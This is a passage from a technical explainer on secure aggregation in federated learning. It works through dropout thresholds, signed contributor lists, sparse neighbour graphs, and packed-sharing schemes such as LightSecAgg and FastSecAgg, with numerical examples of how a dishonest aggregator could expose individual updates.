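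The aggregator can report at most n − t dropouts to each of the n participants, and it must report a party's dropout to t participants to rebuild that party's key. Without accomplices, it can therefore rebuild up to n(n − t)/t keys. Bonawitz and colleagues warned that inconsistent lists could let the aggregator rebuild more secrets than it should, but gave no numbers. The formula above gives the following worst cases for n = 100.

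| Threshold | Keys the aggregator can rebuild | Fewest people in the sum if lists can differ | Fewest if lists must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 96 | 4 | 51 |
| 60 | 66 | 34 | 60 |
| 67 | 49 | 51 | 67 |
| 80 | 25 | 75 | 80 |

The same count explains the higher thresholds in the 2016 version of the protocol, in which participants did not compare lists. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted every sum to cover at least half of the participants. They required t to be above n/2 for an honest-but-curious server, and raised it to 2n/3 for a server that lies about dropouts. At t = 2n/3, the formula gives exactly n/2 keys, leaving a sum over the other n/2 participants.

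Their highest threshold, 4n/5, was for an aggregator that could also read the memory of some phones. They postponed the derivation, noting only in a footnote that it involves bounding the number of shares the aggregator can recover by forging dropouts. A threshold of 2n/3 would be too low against such an aggregator. If it can read 20 of 100 phones, it starts with 20 shares of every key and collects the rest from the other 80 phones. At t = 67 it needs 47 more shares per key, so it can rebuild 56 of those 80 phones' keys and learn a sum over only 24 people. At t = 80 it needs 60 more shares per key and can rebuild only 26 keys, so the sum covers at least 54 people.

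These thresholds left less room for dropouts. With t = 80, a run with 100 phones fails as soon as 21 of them disappear.

### Signing the list

The 2017 protocol has participants compare lists before they release any shares. The comparison has to pass through the aggregator, and digital signatures keep the aggregator from faking it. The check is an extra round between the masked updates and the unmasking:

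1. The aggregator sends each participant the list of people whose masked updates arrived.
2. Each participant checks that the list has at least t names, including its own, then signs the list and returns the signature.
3. The aggregator collects at least t signatures and forwards them to the people who signed.
4. Each participant checks that at least t people on its list have signed exactly the same list. Only then does it release its shares.

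An honest participant signs only one list in each run, but colluders can sign as many as the aggregator wants. Suppose two different lists pass the check, with n₁ honest signatures on one and n₂ on the other. Then n₁ + n_C and n₂ + n_C must both be at least t, so n₁ + n₂ + 2n_C ≥ 2t. Since n₁ + n₂ is at most n − n_C, two lists can pass only if n + n_C ≥ 2t.

So a threshold with 2t > n + n_C also rules out a second list. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* derives the bound from signatures in this way, as does *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022).

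Liu and colleagues also give two small examples of what happens when t is too low. In their protocol, each participant hides its update with a single mask, and the helpers reveal only the combined mask of everyone on a given list. If the aggregator obtains the combined masks for two lists that differ by one participant, it can work out that participant's mask.

In the first example, there are four honest participants and t = 2. The aggregator sends participants 1 and 2 a list that leaves out participant 4, and sends participants 3 and 4 the full list. Each list gets the two signatures it needs, so all four participants proceed. The aggregator then obtains the combined mask of 1, 2 and 3 from the first pair and the combined mask of all four from the second, and subtracts one from the other to get participant 4's mask. At t = 3 the attack fails, because two lists would need six signatures and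 the four participants sign only once each.

The second example has six participants and t = 4. That threshold would be high enough if all six were honest, but participants 1 and 2 collude with the aggregator and sign both lists.

| | List without participant 6 | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Honest participants who receive it | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 |
| Signatures | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Passes the check at t = 4 | Yes | Yes |

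This split would break Google's protocol too. Participants 3 and 4 would release their shares of participant 6's key, participants 5 and 6 would release their shares of its self-mask seed, and the colluders would release their shares of both, giving the aggregator four shares of each secret. At t = 5, each list would need signatures from three honest participants, but only four honest participants can sign the two lists.

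With a high enough threshold, the aggregator can still lie about who dropped out, but it has to send everyone the same list. If t = 67 and all 100 masked updates arrive, it can claim that 33 people dropped out and learn the sum of the other 67 updates. If it sent a different list to 33 people, they would find too few matching signatures and stop, which would have the same effect as 33 dropouts. In either case, the aggregator gets one sum over at least 67 people.

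The security proof compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party. The aggregator and its accomplices may ask this party for the sum of the updates from any set of honest participants they choose, but it refuses if the set has fewer than t − n_C members. The proof shows that a real attack reveals nothing more than such a request would.

The security proof for a malicious aggregator also needs a stronger assumption than the proof for an honest-but-curious one, because a malicious aggregator can wait until it has the masked updates before deciding which parties to declare missing. The simulator, the algorithm that fakes the messages in the proof, must therefore produce the masked updates before it is known what sum they must add up to. Bonawitz and colleagues got around this by assuming a random oracle, an idealised random function whose outputs the simulator can adjust afterwards.

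The check uses little data. With 500 participants and signatures of 64 bytes, a common size, each phone downloads at most 32 kilobytes of signatures. Bonawitz and colleagues expected the check to add only slightly to the overhead. The extra round may matter more because it gives phones another opportunity to drop out, as Liu and colleagues pointed out.

*Fluent* (2024) describes a more compact check based on a threshold signature, which applies secret sharing to a signing key. Each helper returns a partial signature on the lists of survivors and dropouts, and the server can combine these into one full signature only if enough helpers have signed. It then sends everyone that one signature instead of hundreds. The required number of partial signatures must still be high enough that two different versions of the lists cannot both reach it. *TAPAS* (2026), which uses two servers, moves the agreement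 earlier. Clients sign their inputs, and the servers commit to the set of valid signatures before they process any data.

### Honest inputs or dropouts

Unmasking needs t participants, so the protocol tolerates n − t dropouts. A higher threshold makes the protocol safer, but fewer dropouts can then stop it. The table below gives the lowest thresholds that withstand a malicious aggregator when there are 100 participants. Its last column gives the number of dropouts the protocol could tolerate if the aggregator were honest but curious, in which case t = n_C + 1 would be enough.

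| Colluders | Lowest t | Guaranteed honest inputs | Dropouts tolerated | Dropouts tolerated with a curious aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 99 |
| 20 | 61 | 41 | 39 | 79 |
| 33 | 67 | 34 | 33 | 66 |

Protection against lies roughly halves the number of dropouts that the protocol can tolerate.

Raising the threshold t by one adds one guaranteed honest input and removes one tolerable dropout. The two numbers add up to the number of honest participants, because (t − n_C) + (n − t) = n − n_C. With 20 colluders among 100 participants, the total is 80, so raising the guarantee from 41 honest inputs to 60 lowers the number of tolerable dropouts from 39 to 20.

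At t = 67, the protocol withstands 33 colluders and 33 dropouts and guarantees 34 honest inputs. This even split is presumably why two thirds became the usual recommendation. Liu and colleagues treat one third as the most colluders this kind of protocol can withstand, but the inequality allows more if fewer parties drop out. At t = 80, the protocol withstands up to 59 colluders, but only 20 dropouts, and guarantees only 21 honest inputs.

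In Google's production system, 6 to 10% of participants dropped out on average, so a threshold of 80% would have left a reasonable margin. With 20 colluders among 100 parties, a threshold of 80 guarantees 60 honest inputs, compared with 47 at a threshold of 67.

The n in these formulas must count everyone who takes part, which may be more people than the operator planned for. An operator might plan for 100 participants and set t = 51, but invite 130, as Google's server typically did. If all 130 take part, the aggregator can split them into two groups of 65 and get each group to approve a different list.

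For some combinations of colluders and dropouts, no threshold works. The threshold t can be at most n − d to tolerate d dropouts, and it must be greater than (n + n_C)/2 to withstand a malicious aggregator. A threshold can meet both conditions only if n_C + 2d < n. With 20 colluders and 40 dropouts among 100 participants, t would have to be at least 61 and at most 60.

A better masking or sharing scheme would not help as long as participants can communicate only through the aggregator. Suppose a protocol must produce a sum even if 40 of 100 participants drop out after sending their masked updates, and 20 participants collude with the aggregator. Once the aggregator has all the masked updates, it divides the 80 honest participants into two halves and tells each half that the other has dropped out. Each half and the colluders together make 60 participants, so the protocol must produce a sum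 for each half.

The aggregator gets the first half to help it compute the sum of all 100 updates. It tells the second half that the masked update of one person in the first half never arrived, and gets them to help compute the sum of the other 99. The difference between the two sums is that person's update. Neither half can detect the deception, because its members can't tell a false report of 40 lost connections from a true one.

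A much less strict limit also applies when the aggregator is honest but curious. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Zhao and Sun, 2021) proves that secure aggregation against unlimited computing power is impossible if the smallest number of participants who may respond is no greater than the largest number who may collude. The colluders could then produce enough responses themselves to unmask a sum with an honest participant's update and the same sum without it, and subtract one from the other to recover the update.

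Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, describe a scheme that reaches this limit. It tolerates up to n − n_C − 1 dropouts in the unmasking step, or 66 for 100 participants and 33 colluders. The message each helper sends grows with the number of dropouts, from one sixty-seventh of the length of an update when nobody drops out to the full length when only 34 helpers remain. Google's helpers send only short shares of keys, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could break Google's protocol.

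The scheme of Zhu and colleagues sets a minimum number of helpers but no minimum number of contributors. People whose masked updates never arrived can still help with the unmasking, so if only Carla's arrives and everyone else returns to help, the aggregator learns her individual update. Participants in Google's scheme would refuse to unmask such a short list of contributors.

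## Sharing keys with a few neighbours instead of everyone

In Google's 2017 protocol, each phone in a group of 1,000 adds or subtracts 999 pairwise masks, although one mask that the aggregator can't compute would be enough to hide its update. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) therefore has each participant exchange masks and shares with only k neighbours. Later papers call this protocol SecAgg+. Because k only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, each participant's work grows polylogarithmically (as a power of that logarithm) instead of linearly.

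The rest of the protocol hardly changes. Carla still hides her update with a self-mask and pairwise masks, and still splits her self-mask seed and her secret key into shares, but only her neighbours receive the shares. If she drops out, only her neighbours' updates contain pairwise masks that don't cancel, and the aggregator asks them for the shares of her key.

### A threshold for each neighbourhood

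The threshold t now applies to each party's neighbours instead of the whole group. Any t of Carla's k neighbours can rebuild one of her secrets, and the rest of the group can't help or prevent it.

Her privacy can fail in two ways. If t or more of her neighbours collude with the aggregator, they can rebuild both of her secrets and read her update. The honest participants can also split into groups with no masks between them, which lets the aggregator learn a separate sum for each group. For example, if Ana and Ben shared masks only with each other and with colluders, the aggregator would learn the sum of their two updates. *Zeph* (2021), a system for encrypted data streams, represents participants as points in a graph and shared masks as lines between them, and requires the graph to stay connected after the colluders and their lines are removed.

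The protocol can also fail to produce a result. If fewer than t of Carla's neighbours stay to the end, the aggregator cannot remove her remaining masks, and the whole group's sum is useless, even if every other party has enough neighbours left.

If 100 of 1,000 participants collude and the aggregator is honest-but-curious, a threshold of 101 in the 2017 protocol keeps the colluders from rebuilding anyone's secrets. If each participant has only 60 neighbours, the threshold can be at most 60, so there are enough colluders to reach it. Privacy then depends on how the colluders are spread across the neighbourhoods.

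### Drawing the graph and counting the colluders

In the version for an honest-but-curious aggregator, the aggregator generates the graph. *FED-χ²* (2021), which uses the protocol for statistical tests, restates the procedure. The aggregator starts from a Harary graph, which for an even k means placing the participants in a circle and linking each one to the k/2 nearest on each side. It assigns the places at random, so each participant's neighbours are a random sample of k of the other n − 1 participants.

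The number of colluders in such a sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a population without putting anything back. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) uses the same distribution to model whether a subset of participants will be secure and correct. The probability that an honest participant has exactly c colluding neighbours is

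P(c) = C(n_C, c) · C(n − 1 − n_C, k − c) / C(n − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose there are 1,000 participants with 60 neighbours each, and 100 of them collude while another 100 drop out. An honest participant has six colluding neighbours on average. The chance of having twelve or more is about 1.2%, so roughly eleven of the 900 honest participants will have that many. The threshold has to be high enough to protect even the honest participant with the most colluding neighbours.

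The chance that colluders can rebuild one honest person's secrets is the sum of P(c) for all c from t upwards. Multiplying this by 900 gives an upper limit on the chance that it happens to any honest person. The calculation for dropouts is similar. Recovery fails for a person if more than k − t of their neighbours drop out, and multiplying the chance of this by 1,000 gives an upper limit for the whole group. With k = 60, the limits are as follows.

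| Threshold t | Someone has at least t colluding neighbours | Someone has fewer than t surviving neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 25 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 35 makes a privacy failure about 800,000 times less likely, but a failed recovery about 160,000 times more likely. A sensible target for privacy failures is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A failed recovery only wastes a training round, so a target of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, is strict enough. Any threshold from 30 to 34 meets both targets. The smallest neighbourhood that can meet both targets has size 52, with t = 28.

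The risk that the honest participants split into separate groups is negligible here. Each participant is linked to the 30 nearest participants on each side of the circle. To cut the circle in two, colluders and dropouts would have to fill two separate stretches of at least 30 consecutive places. With 200 colluders and dropouts in total, the chance of this is below 10⁻³⁹.

Each additional neighbour reduces the failure probabilities by a roughly constant factor, so k can grow very slowly as the group grows. A group of a billion has a million times as many people whose neighbours might include too many colluders or dropouts as a group of 1,000. Yet with the same fractions of colluders and dropouts, 90 neighbours and a threshold of 46 meet both targets. According to Bell and colleagues, their protocol can handle a billion participants with the same overhead per participant as the 2017 protocol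 has with a thousand.

The calculation holds even when people drop out together. If a mobile network fails and 100 phones disappear at once, they are still scattered randomly across the graph. But the colluders must be fixed before anyone draws the graph. An attacker who could see the graph first and then choose 100 phones to break into could take over all 60 of Carla's neighbours.

### Keeping the aggregator from choosing the neighbours

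An aggregator that draws the graph dishonestly has an even easier job. With t = 30, it needs only 30 accomplices to expose Carla, and it can reuse them against other victims. In the version for a lying aggregator, participants therefore choose their own neighbours. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, give the steps in full:

1. The aggregator collects everyone's public keys and sends each participant a short hash computed from the whole list. The hash is the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that allows a short proof that a particular entry is on the list.
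2. Each participant picks k others at random and tells the aggregator whom it has picked.
3. The aggregator sends each participant the keys of the people it picked and of those who picked it, with a proof for each key.
4. A participant stops if a proof fails, if somebody it picked is missing, or if it receives more than 4k keys. This allows for its own k choices and up to 3k people who chose it.

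The aggregator must commit to the list before it can learn which numbers Carla picked. If it knew beforehand that she had picked 17 and 230, it could send her keys it had made itself under those numbers. Accomplices gain no shares by picking Carla, because she gives shares only to the people she picked.

With these proofs, Carla also doesn't need to download the other keys to check that a key belongs to the list. The length of each proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

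None of this helps if the list is full of invented participants. Bell and colleagues therefore assume in their second setting, which they call "semi-malicious", that the aggregator behaves honestly while it collects the public keys, though it may lie freely afterwards. Bell, Gascón and colleagues note that a public-key infrastructure removes the need for this assumption. Without one, the assumption is hard to defend because every training round has a new set-up. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) argue in *Flamingo* that nobody can guarantee an attacker will behave honestly during every set-up.

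### Lies within a neighbourhood

In a sparse graph, participants can't all sign one list of contributors as in the 2017 protocol, because they know only about their own neighbours. Instead, after the masked updates arrive, the aggregator tells each participant which of its neighbours are present. The participant signs a confirmation for each of them, and releases its own shares only after enough neighbours have confirmed that it is present. The aggregator therefore can't get Carla's shares while telling most of her neighbours that she has dropped out.

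The threshold must also be higher than for an honest-but-curious aggregator. The inequality from the 2017 protocol now applies to each neighbourhood, so if c of Carla's k neighbours collude, 2t must be greater than k + c.

In the example with 60 neighbours, the privacy target requires allowing for up to 29 colluding neighbours, so t must be at least 45. Recovery then fails if anyone loses 16 or more neighbours, which has up to an 11% chance of happening per run. So no threshold works with 60 neighbours, and the group needs a larger k. However large k is, the limit from the full graph still applies: γ + 2δ < 1, where γ is the fraction of colluders and δ the fraction of dropouts.

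### How many people the sum covers

The local threshold is the number of neighbours needed to open one person's secret, not the number of contributors to the sum. In the example, 30 neighbours can open a secret, while the sum contains at least 800 honest updates.

Against an honest-but-curious aggregator, the protocol guarantees one sum over all participants whose masked updates arrived, if at most δn participants dropped out. If more drop out, the aggregator stops without a result. The sum therefore covers at least (1 − δ)n participants, of whom at least (1 − δ − γ)n are honest. The guarantee fails with probability at most 2⁻σ. The designer chooses the security parameter σ and uses it to set k and t. The targets above correspond to σ = 40.

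This minimum depends on the aggregator following the protocol. No participant sees the full list of contributors, so participants can't count them the way they can in the 2017 protocol.

The semi-malicious version has a weaker guarantee, with an additional parameter α between 0 and 1. A lying aggregator can divide the participants into separate groups and learn the sum of each group, but each group must contain at least a fraction α of the participants. This guarantee also fails with probability at most 2⁻σ.

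The confirmations protect small groups. Carla's neighbours are a random sample, so a group containing 1% of all participants will contain only about 1% of her neighbours. If the aggregator cuts that group off from everyone else, she won't receive enough confirmations from inside it and will refuse to release her shares. Colluders will confirm anything, so α must also allow for them.

Bell and colleagues give an example with 10,000 participants, of whom up to 5% collude and up to 5% drop out. Each participant needs to communicate with only about 300 others (3%) for its update to be added to those of at least 5,000 others, except with the small failure probability. 10,000 participants can't form two separate groups of that size, so the aggregator can learn only one sum.

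Most of those 300 neighbours are needed because the aggregator might lie. By the calculation above, 40 would be enough for the same group if the aggregator were honest but curious.

With more colluders and dropouts, the guaranteed minimum can fall below half of the group. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 participants, 20% colluders and 20% dropouts, α is less than 0.5, so a lying aggregator can learn the sums of two subsets. It can't isolate anyone by subtracting one sum from the other, because the subsets share no members. But each sum covers fewer people than the operator probably intended, and the 2017 protocol with a high enough threshold would have revealed only one sum.

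### What the sparse graph saves

The table compares the work the two protocols require with 1,000 participants, 10% dropouts and an honest-but-curious aggregator. The figures follow from the number of links in each graph.

| | Everyone linked | 60 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Masks each participant generates | 1,000 | 61 |
| Packets of shares each participant sends | 999 | 60 |
| Masks the aggregator recomputes | 90,900 | about 6,300 |

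Google's 2017 prototype took 179 seconds to unmask a sum of this size, with 100,000 entries per update. At the same speed per mask, 6,300 masks would take about 12 seconds. In general, a participant's work falls from O(n² + mn) to roughly O(m log n) for long updates of m entries, and the aggregator's from O(mn²) to O(mn log n). Mehmood and colleagues describe the server's communication and verification work as falling from O(n²) to O(n log n).

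The amount of data that participants transfer changes less, because the update takes up most of it. Bell, Gascón and colleagues calculated the traffic for 1,000 participants with updates of 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) entries. An unprotected update takes 705 kilobytes, and the 2020 protocol takes 1,030 kilobytes when colluders and dropouts each make up 5% of the group. Of that, the entries take 1,024 kilobytes because each needs room for a 32-bit sum, which leaves about 6 kilobytes for keys, shares and everything else. The 2017 protocol needed 229 kilobytes for keys and shares in a group of about the same size. When colluders and dropouts each make up a third of the group, the 2020 protocol's total rises only to 1,062 kilobytes.

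### Adding up the keys before making the mask

Even though the graph reduces the number of masks, generating them is still the slowest part because each participant has to expand dozens of seeds into vectors as long as its update. *ACORN* is mainly about checking participants' inputs, but it also contains a faster protocol, RLWE-SecAgg, which uses the same graph and t-of-k sharing but needs only one long mask per participant.

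Its masks are based on a lattice problem called ring learning with errors. Multiplying a short secret key s by a public matrix A gives a long vector A · s, and adding a little random noise makes the result look random to anyone without the key. Multiplication by A is linear, so the mask for the sum of two keys is the sum of their masks, apart from the noise. A participant can therefore expand each seed into a short key of a few thousand entries, add and subtract these keys in the usual pattern, and generate a single long mask from the result.

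The aggregator recovers the sum of the keys that haven't cancelled, computes one mask from it and subtracts that mask from the total. This leaves the sum of the updates plus noise. The noise is always a multiple of T, a number larger than any possible sum, so the aggregator can remove it by taking the remainder modulo T.

The aggregator also learns the total of the keys and of the noise. Bell, Gascón and colleagues point out that such a total does reveal something about the individual keys, contrary to the assumption behind an earlier lattice protocol. They add a second noise term to each mask and prove that this compensates for the leak.

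They compared the two kinds of mask on one thread of a laptop with a 3 GHz Intel processor and found the following times.

| Task | 2020 masks | Lattice masks |
|---|---|---|
| Participant masks 65,536 entries of 16 bits, group of 500 | 65 ms | 17 ms |
| Participant masks 1,048,576 entries of 16 bits, group of 500 | 1.06 s | 0.13 s |
| Aggregator unmasks 1,048,576 one-bit entries, group of 10,000 with 10% dropouts | 1,650 s | 10.3 s |

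The aggregator benefits most, because it no longer expands a long mask for every self-mask and every broken link. The advantage disappears for short updates, because generating the short keys takes longer than expanding ordinary masks. Messages are also slightly larger, at 1,111 kilobytes instead of 1,030 in the example with 1,000 participants and 5% colluders and dropouts.

Faster masks don't reduce how many times phones have to respond. According to Ma and colleagues, the version of the 2020 protocol that withstands a lying aggregator takes six steps, three of them for set-up. Participants have to repeat all six in every training round, because the aggregator may have rebuilt some of the old keys, and reusing them would expose later updates.

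## Sharing the masks or the updates themselves: cheaper recovery and its limits

In Google's 2017 protocol and its sparse successor, participants share short keys, and the aggregator must expand more of these keys into long masks each time a participant drops out. In other protocols, participants share the whole mask or update vector. Because shares are additive, each helper can add up its shares of everyone's vectors and send only the total. The aggregator then rebuilds one combined vector, however many participants have dropped out.

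The obstacle to sharing masks or updates directly is that a Shamir share is as long as the secret, so with 100 participants, each would have to send 99 vectors as long as its update. Packed secret sharing shortens the shares but requires more helpers to rebuild the secret.

### Several secrets in one polynomial

Matthew Franklin and Moti Yung introduced packed sharing in 1992. Shamir's polynomial holds one secret, at x = 0, while a packed polynomial holds k secrets at k different points, none of which belongs to a participant. According to *DMM* (2024), which uses packed sharing to add privacy noise in federated learning, the polynomial has degree at most T + k − 1 if any T shares must reveal nothing. Rebuilding the secrets therefore takes T + k shares instead of T + 1. Each share is still a single number, so a participant can cut a long vector into k pieces and hand out shares that are only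 1/k as long as the vector.

For example, an owner wants to share the secrets 7 and 4 modulo 31 so that no single party learns anything (T = 1, k = 2). The owner needs a polynomial of degree at most 2 with f(0) = 7 and f(−1) = 4. These conditions leave one coefficient free. The owner randomly picks 5 as the coefficient of x², which gives f(x) = 7 + 8x + 5x². The first three parties receive f(1) = 20, f(2) = 12 and f(3) = 14. The weights for recovering f(0) are 3, −3 and 1, as before, and the weighted sum is 38, or 7 modulo 31. The weights for recovering f(−1) are 6, −8 and 3, and the weighted sum is 66, or 4 modulo 31.

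One party alone learns nothing, because every pair of secrets fits its share equally well. Two parties can't compute either secret, but parties 1 and 2 can work out that the second secret is three times the first plus 14, modulo 31, which cuts the number of possible pairs from 961 to 31. Packed sharing therefore lets groups of more than T but fewer than T + k parties learn partial information about the secrets, whereas in Shamir's scheme a group learns either everything or nothing.

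### LightSecAgg: one mask for each participant

*LightSecAgg* applies packed sharing to masks. Its design parameters are T, the largest number of colluders to withstand; D, the largest number of dropouts to tolerate; and U, the number of helpers who must respond at the end. U must be greater than T and at most n − D.

1. Each participant draws a random mask as long as its update and cuts it into U − T pieces. It adds T random pieces of the same length, encodes all U pieces into n shares, and sends one encrypted share to each participant through the aggregator.
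2. Each participant adds its mask to its update and sends the result to the aggregator.
3. The aggregator announces whose masked updates have arrived. Each of these participants adds up its shares of those people's masks and sends the total. From any U totals the aggregator can compute the sum of the masks, which it subtracts from the sum of the masked updates.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla hold the updates 12, 30 and 25 again, but now calculate modulo 101. With T = 1 and U = 2, each mask has only one piece. Each person draws a mask z and a random number r, then computes the shares 2z + r for Ana, z + r for Ben and r − z for Carla.

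| | z | r | Share for Ana | Share for Ben | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 17 | 97 | 57 | 52 |
| Ben | 85 | 50 | 18 | 34 | 14 |

Carla hands out her shares but drops out before sending her masked update. The other two masked updates add up to 66. Ana sends 97 + 18, or 14 modulo 101, and Ben sends 57 + 34 = 91. The aggregator subtracts Ben's total from Ana's and gets −77, or 24 modulo 101, which is the sum of their two masks. It then subtracts 24 from 66 to get 42, the sum of their updates, 12 and 30.

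In the same situation, Google's protocol had to remove four masks from the total. LightSecAgg removes only one, and would do the same if hundreds of people had dropped out. It also doesn't need a second kind of mask to protect updates that arrive late. If Carla's masked update arrives after all, her mask still hides it, because Ana and Ben left their shares of that mask out of their totals.

Since the masks don't have to cancel in pairs, participants also don't need to know in advance whose updates the aggregator will add together. Unlike with pairwise masks, the aggregator can collect updates that participants started in different training rounds, and the helpers then add up the matching shares.

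### What shorter shares cost

Packing reduces the number of dropouts the protocol can tolerate. With k pieces and T colluders, the protocol needs T + k helpers, so it tolerates n − T − k dropouts among n participants. The table shows the choices for 100 participants and 50 colluders.

| Pieces k | Helpers needed | Dropouts tolerated | Shares each participant sends, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | 99 |
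| 10 | 60 | 40 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 70 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 2.5 |

Even with 40 pieces, a participant sends 2.5 times as much data in shares as in its masked update. In Google's protocol, a participant in a group of this size sends only a few dozen kilobytes of keys and shares. LightSecAgg therefore saves the aggregator computing time but makes phones transfer more data, although they can do so while still training.

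The LightSecAgg paper measured both effects with 200 participants on a 320-megabit connection, with T set to 100. The participants trained an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. The table gives seconds per training round, including 23 seconds of training.

| | 10% dropouts | 30% dropouts | 50% dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightSecAgg, preparing the shares | 69 | 69 | 191 |
| LightSecAgg, total | 145 | 145 | 300 |
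| Sparse-graph protocol, total | 471 | 538 | 608 |
| Google's 2017 protocol, total | 1,048 | 1,632 | 2,216 |

LightSecAgg takes the same time at 10% dropouts as at 30%. Both runs used U = 140, so each mask had 40 pieces. At 10%, U could have been as high as 180 helpers. A larger U shortens the shares but makes decoding harder, and 140 was the fastest choice. At 50% dropouts, U could be only one more than T, so each mask had a single piece and each participant had to send about 240 million entries instead of 6 million. LightSecAgg was still twice as fast as the sparse-graph protocol, but its running time doubled.

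The security proof covers only an honest-but-curious aggregator. A dishonest aggregator could get Carla's mask by sending out two different lists of contributors, as in the examples from Liu and colleagues. If 50 of 100 participants collude with it and U = 70, it could send the full list to 20 honest participants and a list without Carla to the other 30. With the colluders answering for both lists, it would have 70 totals for the first and 80 for the second, enough to compute both sums of masks and subtract one from the other to get Carla's.

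Raising U to 80 would not fully solve the problem. The aggregator could complete the first list with 30 honest participants, then get 70 shares of Carla's mask from the other 20 and the colluders. That is too few to rebuild the mask but more than T, so the shares would reveal relations between its pieces. Participants would have to compare lists before they answer, as in Google's protocol.

### FastSecAgg: no masks at all

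*FastSecAgg* (Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020) had already removed the masks by secret-sharing the updates themselves. Participants exchange keys in the first round and send one another encrypted shares of their updates in the second. In the third, each participant adds up the shares it has received and sends the total to the aggregator, which rebuilds the sum of the updates.

Sharing the masks or the updates changes what participants can learn by colluding without the aggregator. In Google's protocol, they learn nothing. In LightSecAgg, enough of them could rebuild another participant's mask, but they would still need the masked update to recover the update itself. In FastSecAgg, enough of them can rebuild the update directly.

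FastSecAgg also replaces the packed polynomial with a scheme based on the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for converting a list of numbers into a list of frequencies. The sender arranges secrets, random numbers and zeros in a grid and transforms them into frequencies, which are the shares. The zeros force the shares to satisfy simple equations. In an example with 30 participants, the shares fill a five-by-six grid in which every row and column adds up to zero. If only one share in a row is missing, the aggregator can calculate it from the others. Filling that gap may leave a column with only one missing share, which the aggregator can calculate in the same way, and so on until the grid is full.

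The method can fail with only four dropouts. If the four participants at the corners of a rectangle drop out, each affected row and column has two gaps, and the aggregator can't fill any of them. There are 150 such rectangles among the 27,405 ways to choose four participants out of 30, so four random dropouts cause a failure about once in 180 runs. Kadhe and colleagues therefore promise recovery only with high probability, and only if the dropouts are random. They argue that this is reasonable because phones lose their connections by accident, while attacks on privacy are deliberate. An attacker who chooses the dropouts can make a run fail but can't expose anyone's update.

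Kadhe and colleagues' scheme gives up much of the dropout tolerance of a packed polynomial. With 100 participants, one of its settings packs 20 values into each sharing, withstands 10 colluders and tolerates 9 random dropouts. A packed polynomial with the same 20 values and 10 colluders would need 30 helpers, so it would tolerate any 70 dropouts. A variant for large groups does somewhat better. The number of values it packs is 22.5% of the group's size, and it withstands 22.5% colluders and tolerates 10% dropouts.

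In return, the aggregator's work grows as O(m log n) for updates of m entries, compared with O(mn²) in Google's protocol. But LightSecAgg achieved the same growth rate a year later while still protecting against the worst pattern of dropouts, so giving up that protection now looks unnecessary.

### The least that participants must send

Zhao and Sun asked how little communication any such protocol could use if it had to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power. They first explained why one round of messages isn't enough. If Carla might drop out, the aggregator must be able to compute the sum of Ana's and Ben's updates from their two messages alone. It can still do this if she stays, and subtracting that sum from the total of all three gives it Carla's update. The participants must therefore withhold some information until they know who is on the list.

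In Zhao and Sun's two-round model, at least U participants respond in each round and up to T can collude with the aggregator. Secure aggregation is impossible if U ≤ T. If U > T, each participant must send at least one symbol (one entry of a vector) in the first round for every symbol of the sum, and at least 1/(U − T) symbols in the second. Their scheme reaches both minimums. The table shows these minimums for 100 participants and U = 70.

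| Colluders T | Each helper sends, in updates | 70 helpers send together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/20 | 3.5 |
| 65 | 1/5 | 14 |
| 69 | 1 | 70 |
| 70 | impossible | impossible |

For an update with a million entries and U = 70 helpers, each helper's message grows from 50,000 entries to 200,000 when T rises from 50 to 65. Colluders' answers may add nothing, because the aggregator already has everything they know. With 50 colluders, the other 20 helpers have to supply all the missing information about the sum, so each must send at least a twentieth of it on average. With 65 colluders, only five honest helpers remain, and each must send at least a fifth on average. For a given update length, the message size depends only on the difference between U and T, not on the size of the whole group.

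LightSecAgg also reaches both minimums, and its participants create their own masks and shares. Zhao and Sun's scheme instead relies on a trusted third party, which has to prepare separate key material for every possible group of survivors. With 100 participants and U = 70, there are about 5 × 10²⁵ such groups.

### When nobody knows how many will drop out

Both schemes fix U in advance. If fewer people drop out than the designers allowed for, the helpers send more than necessary, and if more drop out, the run fails. With 100 participants and 50 colluders, U must be 51 to tolerate up to 49 dropouts. Every helper then sends a message as long as its update, even if nobody drops out.

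Zhu and colleagues' October 2026 scheme avoids this because its messages grow only with the actual number of dropouts. Each helper holds several layers of shares and sends them in order until the aggregator has enough. If S participants drop out in the unmasking round, each remaining helper sends a message 1/(n − T − S) the length of an update. With 100 participants and 50 colluders, this fraction is 1/50 if nobody drops out and 1/40 after ten dropouts. The message reaches the length of a full update, which the fixed design always needs, only at 49 dropouts.

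Their example has five participants, two colluders and masks of six entries. If all five participants respond, each sends two numbers from the first layer, which are points on two polynomials of degree 4. Five points determine each polynomial. If one participant is missing, the other four also send one number each from the second layer, which contains a second copy of the highest coefficient of each first-layer polynomial. Once the aggregator knows these coefficients, it only has to find polynomials of degree 3, and four points are enough for that. If two participants are missing, the other three also send numbers from a third layer, for a total of six numbers each.

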